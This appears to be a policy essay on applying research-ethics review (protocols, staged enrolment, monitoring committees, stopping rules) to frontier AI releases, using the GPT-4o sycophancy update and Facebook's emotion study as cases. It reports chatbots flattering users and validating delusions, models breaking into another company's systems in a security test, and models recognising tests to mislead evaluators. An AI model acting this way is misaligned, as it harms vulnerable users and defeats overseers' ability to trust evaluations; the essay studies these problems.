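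An American psychologist who wants to watch ten students talk to a chatbot normally has to send a plan to the university's review office. Yet a company can offer the same chatbot to a hundred million people, keep their conversations, including questions about their illnesses, and train its next model on them without any such review.

The companies' own explanations support the critics. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to deal with AI's safety problems. Under this approach, a company learns from each release before it offers something more powerful, so OpenAI can hardly deny that it releases models partly to learn from them. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi replied in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill, that nobody would accept this reasoning from the maker of a drug with known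 safety problems. He wants companies to test their products on informed volunteers first.

In a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted on the blog ayjay, the psychologist Celeste Kidd compares OpenAI's approach to putting a possible carcinogen in the drinking water and waiting to see what happens. She worries that misinformation could do harm that a later fix cannot undo, because people learning about a new subject quickly form lasting opinions.

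More recent critics point to deaths. MedCity News (2025) describes a woman called Sophie who told a chatbot about her intentions before she took her own life. The chatbot had not encouraged her, but it had no way to alert anyone. Annika Schoene, a researcher interviewed for the article, was reminded of the Tuskegee study, because review boards came only after research had harmed many people. The cases are similar in that harm came before oversight, but less similar in conduct, since the Tuskegee researchers knowingly withheld a treatment. Miller (2026), the director of the campaign group PauseAI UK, begins with Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after talking to a Character.AI chatbot for ten months. Miller argues that society's resilience depends on how soon the law requires people to find such dangers before they cause harm. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*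 (Barnes, 2026), published in November, accused Anthropic of experimenting on the public as the company prepared to sell shares, but granted that it had made an effort on safety.

The Dartmouth therapy trial gives this argument some support. The researchers built their chatbot for therapy, yet staff still had to step in repeatedly. People in similar distress who turn to a general chatbot usually have no clinician monitoring the conversation.

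### Three cases under the Common Rule

None of this makes releasing a model human-subjects research under American law. The Common Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), covers only federally supported or regulated research on human subjects that aims to produce generalizable knowledge. Privately funded work on an ordinary chatbot does not meet the funding condition, so the rule normally covers none of the three cases below. The last column shows what would change if a federal agency paid for the work.

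| What the company does | Is it research? | Are the users human subjects? | With federal funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a model and trains the next one on users' conversations | Probably not, if the aim is a better product | They would be if it were research, since the conversations are private and tied to accounts | Probably no review |
| Gives two versions to different users and compares the results | It depends on what the company wants to learn | They would be if it were research, since the company changes what they see in order to study them | Review if the aim is general knowledge |
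| Studies users' wellbeing and publishes the results | Yes | Yes | Review, unless an exemption applies |

Ordinary releases are the most disputed case. Some critics argue that a trained model is itself general knowledge, because it captures patterns in human behaviour that hold well beyond the people who supplied the data. The government's former advisory committee gave this view some support when it compared developing an algorithm for use on other people to developing a diagnostic test. But every improved product, such as a more comfortable mattress, contains some general knowledge, and its maker is still mainly trying to sell it.

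A federal grant brings only the funded research under the rule, unless the company has promised to treat its other projects the same way. The wording therefore doesn't support critics' further suggestion that a company which has ever taken federal research money may be breaking the rule.

Comparing two versions is much closer to a laboratory experiment. In a 2016 interview, Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook probably had tens of thousands of versions running at any time, and that an engineer could test an idea on 10,000 or 100,000 people to see how it affected sharing, revenue and other measures. Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University, quotes the interview in the Hill article *Why the Senate may be accidentally giving carte blanche to unethical AI?* He argues that such tests produce knowledge about people's habits and state of mind, not just the product, and that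 OpenAI could run large social experiments in the same way. He wants the law to require ethical oversight like that in universities.

Under the Common Rule, whether a release counts as research depends on what the company intends. If a company gives half of a group of users a more flattering chatbot to see which version keeps more subscribers, it is testing a product, but if it does so to learn whether flattery makes people lonelier, it is doing research. The users receive the same replies and run the same risk either way. With federal funding, the loneliness study would need a board's review, because the exemption for brief and harmless behavioural interventions applies only to people who have agreed to take part.

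*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, is a real example of the third case. In one part, 981 people used different configurations of ChatGPT in a 28-day trial that a review board had approved. In the other, the researchers used software to search more than three million conversations from ordinary users for signs such as loneliness and dependence, and collected 4,076 survey responses. Nobody read the conversations for the study, but the researchers linked the results to internal user identifiers to follow people over time. In both parts, very heavy use went together with signs of emotional dependence, though this does not show which caused the other.

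If OpenAI's analysis of its users' conversations had been federally funded, it would probably also have needed a board's review, because records linked to user identifiers do not normally fit the exemption for reusing private information. Without such funding, OpenAI could analyse the conversations on its own authority. Phang and colleagues' summary of the work mentions a review board only for the trial. If no board reviewed the analysis, the trial's volunteers had more formal protection than the users whose conversations the software searched.

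Risk helps determine how closely a board examines a study, but only after funding and purpose have brought the study under the federal rule. A professor with a federal grant who surveys adults about breakfast must at least establish that the survey is exempt, while a company needs no board review to release a chatbot that might encourage a suicidal teenager. The rule has this scope because the government made it a condition of its own research funding and never wrote a general law on experiments.

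### Facebook's emotion study

The outcry in 2014 over Facebook's study showed how the public sees this gap. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread online. Software labelled a friend's post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. Some users saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Each targeted post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID, though it stayed on the friend's own page. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Anyone who viewed Facebook in English could be selected, which presumably included people with depression.

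On average, people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates and about four more negative words per ten thousand. Effects this small are reassuring about most users, but a few vulnerable ones could have been affected more.

Adam Kramer of Facebook wrote the paper with Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University and Jamie Guillory, Hancock's former student there. They stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. According to *Emotional Contagion* in Bit by Bit, people were outraged that users had given no further consent and that there had been no outside ethics review. The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) reports that Facebook defended itself by saying that everyone who accepts its terms agrees to any experiment it runs.

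Everyone involved in the Facebook study could believe that somebody else had judged its ethics. Cornell's review board had decided that it had nothing to review. The university explained that Facebook had run the experiment independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never user data, so he was not directly engaged in research on people. The published paper, however, credits both Cornell researchers with helping to design the research. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study’s Authorship and Review* (2014) presents these statements together with emails from Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal. Fiske, who had chaired a review board for ten years, understood from the authors that their university's board had approved the study, and she did not want to second-guess it.

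Cornell may still have been right that federal policy did not require its board to review the study. VentureBeat reports that Professor Michelle Meyer agreed, but experts quoted in Relias Media's *Special Report* thought the question was unclear because Cornell itself was subject to federal rules.

Fiske also relayed the justification that the experiment resembled users' everyday experience because Facebook filters their feeds all the time. If a board counted that filtering as part of the daily life against which it measures minimal risk, the company's past manipulation would make its next one look harmless. An AI company could similarly argue that people already talk to chatbots every day, regardless of how those conversations affect them.

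The journal published Verma's expression of concern, and Kramer said the company had been improving its internal review since 2012 and would learn from the reaction. The government revised the Common Rule less than three years later but still left privately funded research of this kind outside it. In the Relias report, the commentator Meslin warned that attacking Facebook could drive such research underground. The worry is reasonable, because people could criticise the study only after it was published. A rule that applied only to published studies would give OpenAI a reason not to publish its next study of users' wellbeing.

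### The case against using review boards

A review board approves a drug's trials, but a regulator such as the FDA decides whether the results justify selling the drug. Mizrahi's comparison with drugs is therefore mainly an argument for a regulator with power over sales. In his scheme, a review board would only oversee the tests on volunteers.

Ordinary businesses also make changes and watch how customers respond. A newspaper tries two headlines, and a supermarket moves the bread. If that were enough to make an experiment, boards would have to review millions of trivial ones. Critics can answer that they care about products with uncertain and possibly serious effects, such as a new model whose developer cannot be sure how it will answer someone in crisis. That limit is sensible, but it would need new law because it replaces the Common Rule's tests of funding and purpose with a test of risk.

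Consent is a harder problem. A company cannot talk individually with a billion users, and few of them would read a longer consent form. Users also have little chance to refuse a model built into the software they use at work. Fortune (2025) reported in October on an open letter whose signatories accused companies of pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without "broad public consent". Legislatures, unlike consent forms, can provide something like public consent.

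A board can waive consent when it is impracticable to obtain, but only if the risk is minimal. The critics want review because they think the risk may be serious, and a board that agreed with them could not grant the waiver. Since the company could not obtain proper consent from everyone either, the board would have to refuse nearly every general release. Few people who ask for ethics review seem to want that result.

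The gravest harms may also reach people who never use the model. A criminal who uses it to break into a hospital's network can harm patients who have never opened a chatbot. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that the economic effects of chatbots fall on marginalised populations, and that developing chatbots affects workers around the world and damages the environment. Users cannot consent for any of these people. Boards mainly protect the subjects of a study, and under the clause on long-range effects they should disregard much of how applying the results affects everyone else.

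Taylor agrees that the harm spreads widely and takes this as a reason to broaden the idea of an experiment. Stanford's ethics panel shows that reviewers can at least discuss harm to society before a project starts, but advising on grants is very different from controlling a commercial release.

Delaying a helpful model can harm people, but a board would rarely see that harm because nobody files a report about those who went without the model. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that measuring a chatbot's effect on people requires comparing it with whatever they would otherwise have done. A chatbot may leave someone worse off if it replaces a good therapist, but better off if they would otherwise have talked to nobody.

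A company that waits alone may also lose customers to competitors that do not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the share filing that Anthropic will not slow frontier model development unless the rest of the industry does too. Critics can fairly answer that this is an argument for binding every company at once. A national law could bind domestic firms, but it would not slow a foreign rival's research.

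Other forms of regulation might work better. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, recommends European food law as a model because it defines "safe", makes sellers responsible for meeting that standard, and has public inspectors take samples. By contrast, Belli writes, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 still rely mainly on companies' own assessments. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants American courts to hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) recommends rules on chatbots' design features, transparency, and independent public oversight, and would have legislators check later whether the law had worked.

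Engineers can also test a model without experimenting on anyone. Two developers of a stress test for chatbots told Psychiatric Times (2026) that it is possible to simulate vulnerable patients and detect whether a chatbot's behaviour drifts over a long conversation. A company could run thousands of these conversations before release. It would not learn how real patients will respond, but it could find the chatbot's worst replies before a person in distress receives them.

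The critics' best answer to all these proposals is that inspectors need to know what to look for. Food inspectors know which bacteria are dangerous, but a safety standard written for AI in 2022 might not have covered therapy, because OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become popular as a psychotherapist, according to Psychiatric Times (2025). Review boards are used to judging proposals without a complete list of hazards. Even so, a board that read OpenAI's plans in 2022 would have seen a general assistant and probably missed the same danger. This weakens the case for relying on a single approval before release and makes monitoring afterwards more important.

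The other proposals have weaknesses too. Courts usually act after someone has been hurt, although the threat of damages may make companies more careful beforehand. Inspectors would find it harder to sample conversations than food because, as Belli points out, only the user and the company can see the conversations.

### What the dispute turns on

The two sides disagree most about whether an ordinary release counts as an experiment, and least about whether a test of two versions does. A company that randomly gives some users a more flattering chatbot to learn how it affects them is running an experiment by any scientific standard. It could describe the plan to a board in a few pages, including the number of users, the expected harm and the result that would end the test. A general release usually has no comparison group or end date, so a board has much less to judge. The argument for ethics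 review is therefore much stronger for studies of users than for releases.

They also have different people in mind when they talk about risk. Critics who cite Sophie or Sewell Setzer are worried about users, whom informed consent and close monitoring are at least meant to protect. Those who worry about attacks on hospitals or lost jobs are thinking of people who never agreed to anything and may not know the model exists. A frontier model can put both groups at risk. Somebody has to decide for the second group how much risk is acceptable, and a legislature or regulator has a better claim to make that decision than a committee chosen by a university or company.

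Whether prior approval is worth the delay depends partly on whether the new model is safer than the current one, which a board may not know when the wait begins. Imagine a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, in which the current model gives a dangerous reply 20 times per million. Each day of waiting allows about 1,000 extra dangerous replies if the replacement would give 10 per million, but prevents about 1,000 if it would give 30. An exception like the Common Rule's for immediate danger could let a company release an urgent fix without waiting. Kidd's comparison with a carcinogen is most persuasive for a model that could help someone do irreversible damage, because the company cannot correct its mistake in the next version. Even a wait of several months might be justified for such a model.

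## Which review practices fit frontier AI deployment

A company or regulator could borrow particular practices from research review without giving a review board power over releases. AI developers already have practices similar to several of these. Practices that depend on knowing who the participants are fit worst, because a chatbot company usually doesn't know who its users are.

### The written protocol

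A trial's protocol states in advance how the researchers will judge the results. Because the board has approved it, the team cannot quietly change the criteria for success after seeing the data.

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they take, and system cards, which report the tests on a particular model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, also requires a transparency report by the time a model is released (McGuireWoods, 2025). But researchers need a review board to approve their protocol before they begin a study, whereas a developer can publish its report on release day, after it has already decided to release the model.

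European rules require companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a release, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Some developers also write a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper raises the question of how developers could apply more consistent criteria for acceptable risk, so that outsiders can compare their decisions.

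Review boards have not solved that problem either. *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Baugh, Bolcic‐Jankovic and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 148 leaders of American boards about trials that give a drug to patients for the first time. While 91% thought their board did an excellent or very good job of weighing risks and benefits, 38% did not call it "very prepared" to analyse the risks to participants. About 73% relied heavily on the drug sponsor's brochure, and only 8% on outside experts. Reviewers of an AI company's protocol would probably depend on the company in the same way.

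A protocol would still be useful if it committed the company to a standard it could later fail to meet. It should state which harms the company will look for after release, how the company will measure them, and which results would lead it to withdraw the model.

### Enrolment in stages

A new drug typically goes to a few dozen people, then to hundreds, then to thousands, and researchers examine the results before each expansion. Eto and colleagues' three-stage framework applies the same idea to AI research. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it runs automated tests, has staff experts try the model by hand, checks safety, and then gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts for features that influence what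 users do, with stopping criteria set beforehand.

The biggest differences between frontier AI deployment and the research that review boards oversee are time and size. OpenAI rolled out one update to all ChatGPT users over two days in April 2025. Harm from a chatbot can take much longer to appear, because it may build up over weeks of conversation.

If a model seriously harms one user in 100,000, the chance that a stage with *n* users includes no such harm is 0.99999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 300,000 users. In general, a test needs about 3/*p* people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects a proportion *p* of users.

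| People in the stage | Rarest harm it would probably include | People harmed at that rate among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

The four-week trial in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration* had nearly 1,000 participants. That was enough to study loneliness, but the trial had only about a 1% chance of including anyone who suffered a harm that affects one in 100,000 people.

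A staged release can limit such harms but not prevent them. In a stage with 300,000 people, an average of three would be harmed. If the company notices and stops the release there, the total stays near three instead of reaching 10,000. For a model that could help someone start an epidemic, even one case is too many, so the evidence has to come from tests done before anyone outside the company has access.

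Crises caused by a model are hard to notice because people also have crises for other reasons. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. By that estimate, a release stage with 300,000 users would include about 210 such people in any week, and three more cases caused by the model would not stand out.

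The company therefore needs a comparison group that keeps the old model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in that 0.07%, at the usual level of statistical significance, it would need about 2.4 million users in each group. No drug company could run a trial that large, but OpenAI reports in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the two groups would make up about 0.5% of its users. The calculation assumes that software can recognise the signs reliably. Errors would make the required groups larger, and OpenAI admits that these conversations are hard to detect and measure.

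Early stages of deployment should be small and closely watched, so that common harms are found while few users are exposed. Later stages need millions of users, a comparison group and several weeks. Even then, some harms will appear only after general release, so monitoring has to continue.

### Data monitoring committees

Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, which Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes as a team of experts who regularly review the data and recommend that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. The sponsor convenes the committee, but its members are independent, as King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* notes.

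A written charter states which questions the committee will answer and what it may recommend. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* reports that the FDA wants members to agree to the charter before they analyse any interim data, and ideally before the first participant enrols. Many trials also set a stopping rule, which specifies a result that would lead the committee to recommend ending the trial early. If the committee chose this threshold after seeing the data, hope or fear could influence its choice.

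FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is not binding. FDA's regulations require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot consent.

AI companies also monitor their results, often faster than any trial does. But the people monitoring them usually work for the company that wants the launch to succeed, and many of their measures track whether users like the product. Medical AI has a similar weakness, even though it has a regulator. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

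Dolin and colleagues want separate statistical tests for changes in the data a tool receives and for declines in its performance. Chatbots need both kinds of test because a model can become riskier when its users change. For example, OpenAI says people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case for a stopping rule is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. According to OpenAI, the chatbot also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

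OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. The company thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Automated tests of a ChatGPT version known internally as HH generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that users preferred HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

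Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, warned that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Employees created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. According to both accounts, the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and let the favourable user data outweigh the testers' doubts. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

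OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users complained at once. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Few drug companies could withdraw a product from everyone in a day. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG for its gains in maths, science and coding.

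The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases aren't limited to the four days of HH, and the count cannot show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, but the cases show the kind of harm a stopping rule should have covered.

### What a stopping rule would have had to specify

A rule that said "stop if users are harmed" would not have helped, because nobody was measuring harm. A workable one would have settled these points before the A/B test:

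- **The measure.** OpenAI could have counted how often each version endorsed a false belief or a dangerous plan, both on fixed test questions and in a sample of real conversations.
- **The comparison.** The old version had to be one that the company already considered acceptable. Compared with GG, HH might have looked only slightly worse.
- **The threshold.** Suppose reviewers check 10,000 personal conversations from each version, and the old version gives a harmful endorsement in 1% of them, or about 100. The company could agree to stop if the new version gives at least 30 more. That rule would catch a version with a true rate of 1.5% about nine times in ten, and would stop an equally safe version about one time in fifty.
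- **The timing.** The company would check at fixed points and keep each stage open long enough for long conversations to develop. Frequent extra checks would cause more false alarms.
- **What popularity can excuse.** Users tend to like flattery, so their approval could not offset a bad result.
- **Expert objections.** If the team responsible for behaviour objected, the rollout would wait until someone had tested the objection.
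- **The response.** The rule would say who halts the rollout and which version users go back to.

The numbers are invented. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that any real threshold involves a trade-off, because a low one disrupts safe work and a high one misses some dangers. Trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop early for success. A company could do the same, since users lose little if it delays an update to a chatbot's personality.

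A committee can also report a problem without stopping the trial. FDA Law Blog notes that the threshold for ending a trial may be higher than that for telling FDA about a serious risk. A similar arrangement would let an AI company keep a useful model available while regulators learn about a worrying signal.

Stopping rules work only for harms that someone has anticipated, but OpenAI had anticipated sycophancy, which its published principles already discouraged. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at the company, said some earlier harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, but it announced no thresholds.

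### Anthropic's 2026 study of its users

Companies can measure this kind of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe false things. In severe cases, Claude agreed with users who believed they were prophets or the targets of a conspiracy.

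Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They consider this a minimum, since someone who acts on a delusion may never come back to mention it.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so OpenAI's mistake was not limited to one company or model. In conversations that users had sent as feedback, such problems also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not establish. A monitoring committee would have had grounds to ask for an explanation before the next release.

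The figures are not precise enough to serve as a stopping rule on their own. The classifier came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a case rated "severe" may be moderate. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not see harm that builds up over several. They also had no comparison group, and some of these users might have held the same beliefs without Claude. An A/B test with the same classifier would provide that comparison.

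### Fresh approval and yearly review

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, changes to a study need a board's approval in advance. The board must also have a procedure for deciding which projects need someone other than the investigators to confirm that nothing important has changed. SB 53 comes closest to this by requiring a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model.

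The size of a modification is a poor guide to its effects. OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively, but later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". A change in the model's behaviour would be a better trigger for fresh review. The company would run the same tests on every update and seek review whenever the results moved beyond an agreed margin.

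Full review of every update would be too slow. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, and without an emergency exception, such a rule would also have delayed the repair it made on a Sunday night. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* cites a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues for medical AI, in which a trial's overseers allow for updates from the start and monitor the system continuously. Reviewers at an AI company could approve in advance the kinds of change the company may make and the tests each change must pass.

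Yearly review has a similar problem, although boards can review a study more often if the risk warrants it. SB 53 requires developers to review their safety frameworks annually and to publish and explain important changes within 30 days. That suits a framework, which may last for years, but a model can reach hundreds of millions of people and be obsolete within a year. It would make more sense to review a model each time its audience grows tenfold or people start using it for something new.

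### Reporting unexpected harm

In federally supported research, reports of unanticipated problems go to the government as well as the board. Drug sponsors must also warn other investigators testing the same drug about serious unexpected reactions it may have caused.

New laws give AI developers a narrower reporting duty. California's SB 53 requires them to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (text of SB 53, CounselStack). Violations can cost up to $1 million each (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours (Bot Mutiny, *NY RAISE Act*, 2026).

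Both laws focus on catastrophes. New York defines catastrophic risk as involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also counts some smaller incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. A chatbot whose flattery leads a user to have a breakdown would probably not qualify, because nobody has stolen it or lost control of it.

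Even some dramatic incidents fall outside the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test, but SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) and later disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). In November, California sued the company, alleging at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which OpenAI lost control of a model (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*).

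Wider definitions would help. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how officials will sort the reports. Sorting will be hard without standards for describing an AI incident, and *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that none exist.

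New York also exempts the reports from its public records law. Secrecy may make companies more candid, and it keeps details of an attack from copycats. But another developer with the same weakness may never hear about it, whereas investigators testing a drug would hear about a safety problem with that drug. The state could publish summaries without names or technical details.

The main problem in overseeing harm to ordinary users is that nobody tells the company about it. Chatbot users lack the named contact and regular appointments that trial participants have, and a person in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to report it. Families, doctors and journalists often find out first. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and a similar channel for psychological harm would let them report cases that the developer's software misses.

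### Children and people in distress

In most studies of children, a parent must give permission, and researchers ask children who are old enough whether they agree. Researchers can also screen adults for suicidal thoughts before enrolling them.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and said in February 2026 that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company had begun searching conversations for signs of self-harm and could alert parents. Psychiatrists who tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, found that it recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

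These measures resemble a trial's safeguards, but they start later. Researchers screen people before exposing them to any risk, while a chatbot company usually learns that a user is fourteen or suicidal from what they type, which requires searching private conversations. Parental controls protect only children whose parents use them.

Excluding vulnerable people is also harder to justify. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and some of those people may have had nobody else to talk to. Distress can also begin partway through a conversation about something else. The safest approach is therefore to make the default model safe for a person in crisis and let adults choose a different style.

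The company can lose users because of that default. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with people. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A review board would not let a researcher weaken a safeguard just because participants found it cold.

### Individual consent

In 2025, OpenAI said it would add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some releases, which is the closest thing chatbot users have to a study participant's consent. The company could tell a few thousand volunteers what was new, what worried it and how to leave. The volunteers would not represent all users, since people who volunteer to test unfinished software are probably more confident with it than most.

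Consent cannot work the same way in a comparison involving millions of people, or in a general release. The FDA requires a monitoring committee for emergency research conducted without consent, which suggests a substitute. An AI company that cannot obtain meaningful consent from its users has a similar reason to let outsiders monitor the results.

The duty to tell participants about important new findings transfers more easily. OpenAI admitted that it had said too little about changes to GPT-4o in its release notes, and promised to explain known limitations even for minor updates. It could also tell users when it discovers a harm in a model they already use.

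| Research practice | Closest practice in AI | A version that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Written protocol | Safety frameworks and system cards | A plan for each release that names measures of harm and grounds for withdrawal |
| Enrolment in stages | A/B tests and gradual rollouts | Longer stages, with millions of users and a comparison group before general release |
| Fresh approval | New reports on substantially modified models | The same tests for every update, with review if behaviour changes |
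| Data monitoring committee | Internal monitoring | Independent members and a stopping rule set beforehand |
| Reports of unexpected harm | Reports of critical safety incidents | A duty that includes serious harm to individual users |
| Yearly review | Annual review of the framework | Review when the audience or its uses change |
| Extra protection | Parental controls and crisis detection | A default model that is safe for people in crisis |
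| Individual consent | Terms of service | Real consent in early tests, and notice with independent monitoring later |

### Where better procedure would not help

All these practices assume that the people at risk are the ones being observed. For example, Hugging Face was not a participant in OpenAI's security test, and no survey of ChatGPT users would have revealed the attack. A monitoring committee could ask for reports of harm to outsiders, but it would rarely know which outsiders had been exposed to a model, so it could not compare them with those who had not.

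The 3/*p* rule also fails for deliberate misuse, because it assumes that harm occurs at random, like an allergic reaction. A criminal looks for the one request in 100,000 that gets past a model's safeguards, and can automate the search. If 300,000 ordinary people use a model without incident, that is reassuring about accidents but provides very little evidence about the risk from attackers.

A model with access to computers can do damage before release, because companies use new models internally to write code and run experiments. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading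 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would add independent testing throughout training and give the state power to order an emergency shutdown. Under such a system, the protocol would have to be written before training, when its authors know least about what the model will be able to do.

A shutdown order would not work on open weights, the published files that let anyone run a model on their own computers, because the developer cannot recall them or see what people do with them. OpenAI could withdraw HH in a day because every copy ran on machines it controlled. Matias and Zhang describe a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. A developer could offer a model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights, which would reveal ordinary faults but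 not what people could do after removing the safeguards.

The last failure is that a language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug cannot recognise a trial. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. *Who Can Say No?* makes the same point about oversight borrowed from slower fields, which never had to deal with a system that "can read the check and plan around it."

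More testing doesn't solve this, because 300,000 test conversations without misbehavior are poor evidence if the model behaves differently outside the test. A staged release helps somewhat because the users are real and there are fewer signs of a test. But if the model misbehaves only when it gets an unusual opportunity, such as access to a company's payment system, even a stage with millions of users might never include one.

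## Who appoints the reviewers and whether they can stop a release

A stopping rule does little good if the people who apply it want the launch to go ahead or have no power to prevent it. A university appoints its review board's members, pays the board's staff, and earns grant money when studies go ahead. The board is therefore not the separate body that critics often picture when they call for something similar for AI. Federal law partly makes up for this lack of independence, but a similar committee that an AI company sets up by itself would lack those legal safeguards.

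### What offsets a university's influence

The Common Rule requires only one board member with no tie to the institution, so the other four members of a five-person board can all be employees. The board can meet without the outside member, because attendance rules require only a majority of members, including a nonscientist. The rule also doesn't define the conflicting interests that bar a member from a review, so a chemist who must stay out of the discussion of her own trial can often vote on a colleague's.

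The power to refuse a study does more to protect a board. If the board turns down a study that would bring in $10 million, the university's president can complain and replace the members when their terms end, but cannot approve the study. Zurich's committee could only advise the Reddit researchers, so it could not stop their study.

The assurance that institutions give the government puts outside pressure on them. In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The university's board had approved the study. The next month the government suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people, and let it resume only after the university had produced a plan to correct its reviews. A university that could have its research suspended over one careless approval has a good reason not to interfere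 with its board. But the threat works only if someone checks, and the federal office responsible has lost most of its staff.

### Boards that charge for reviews

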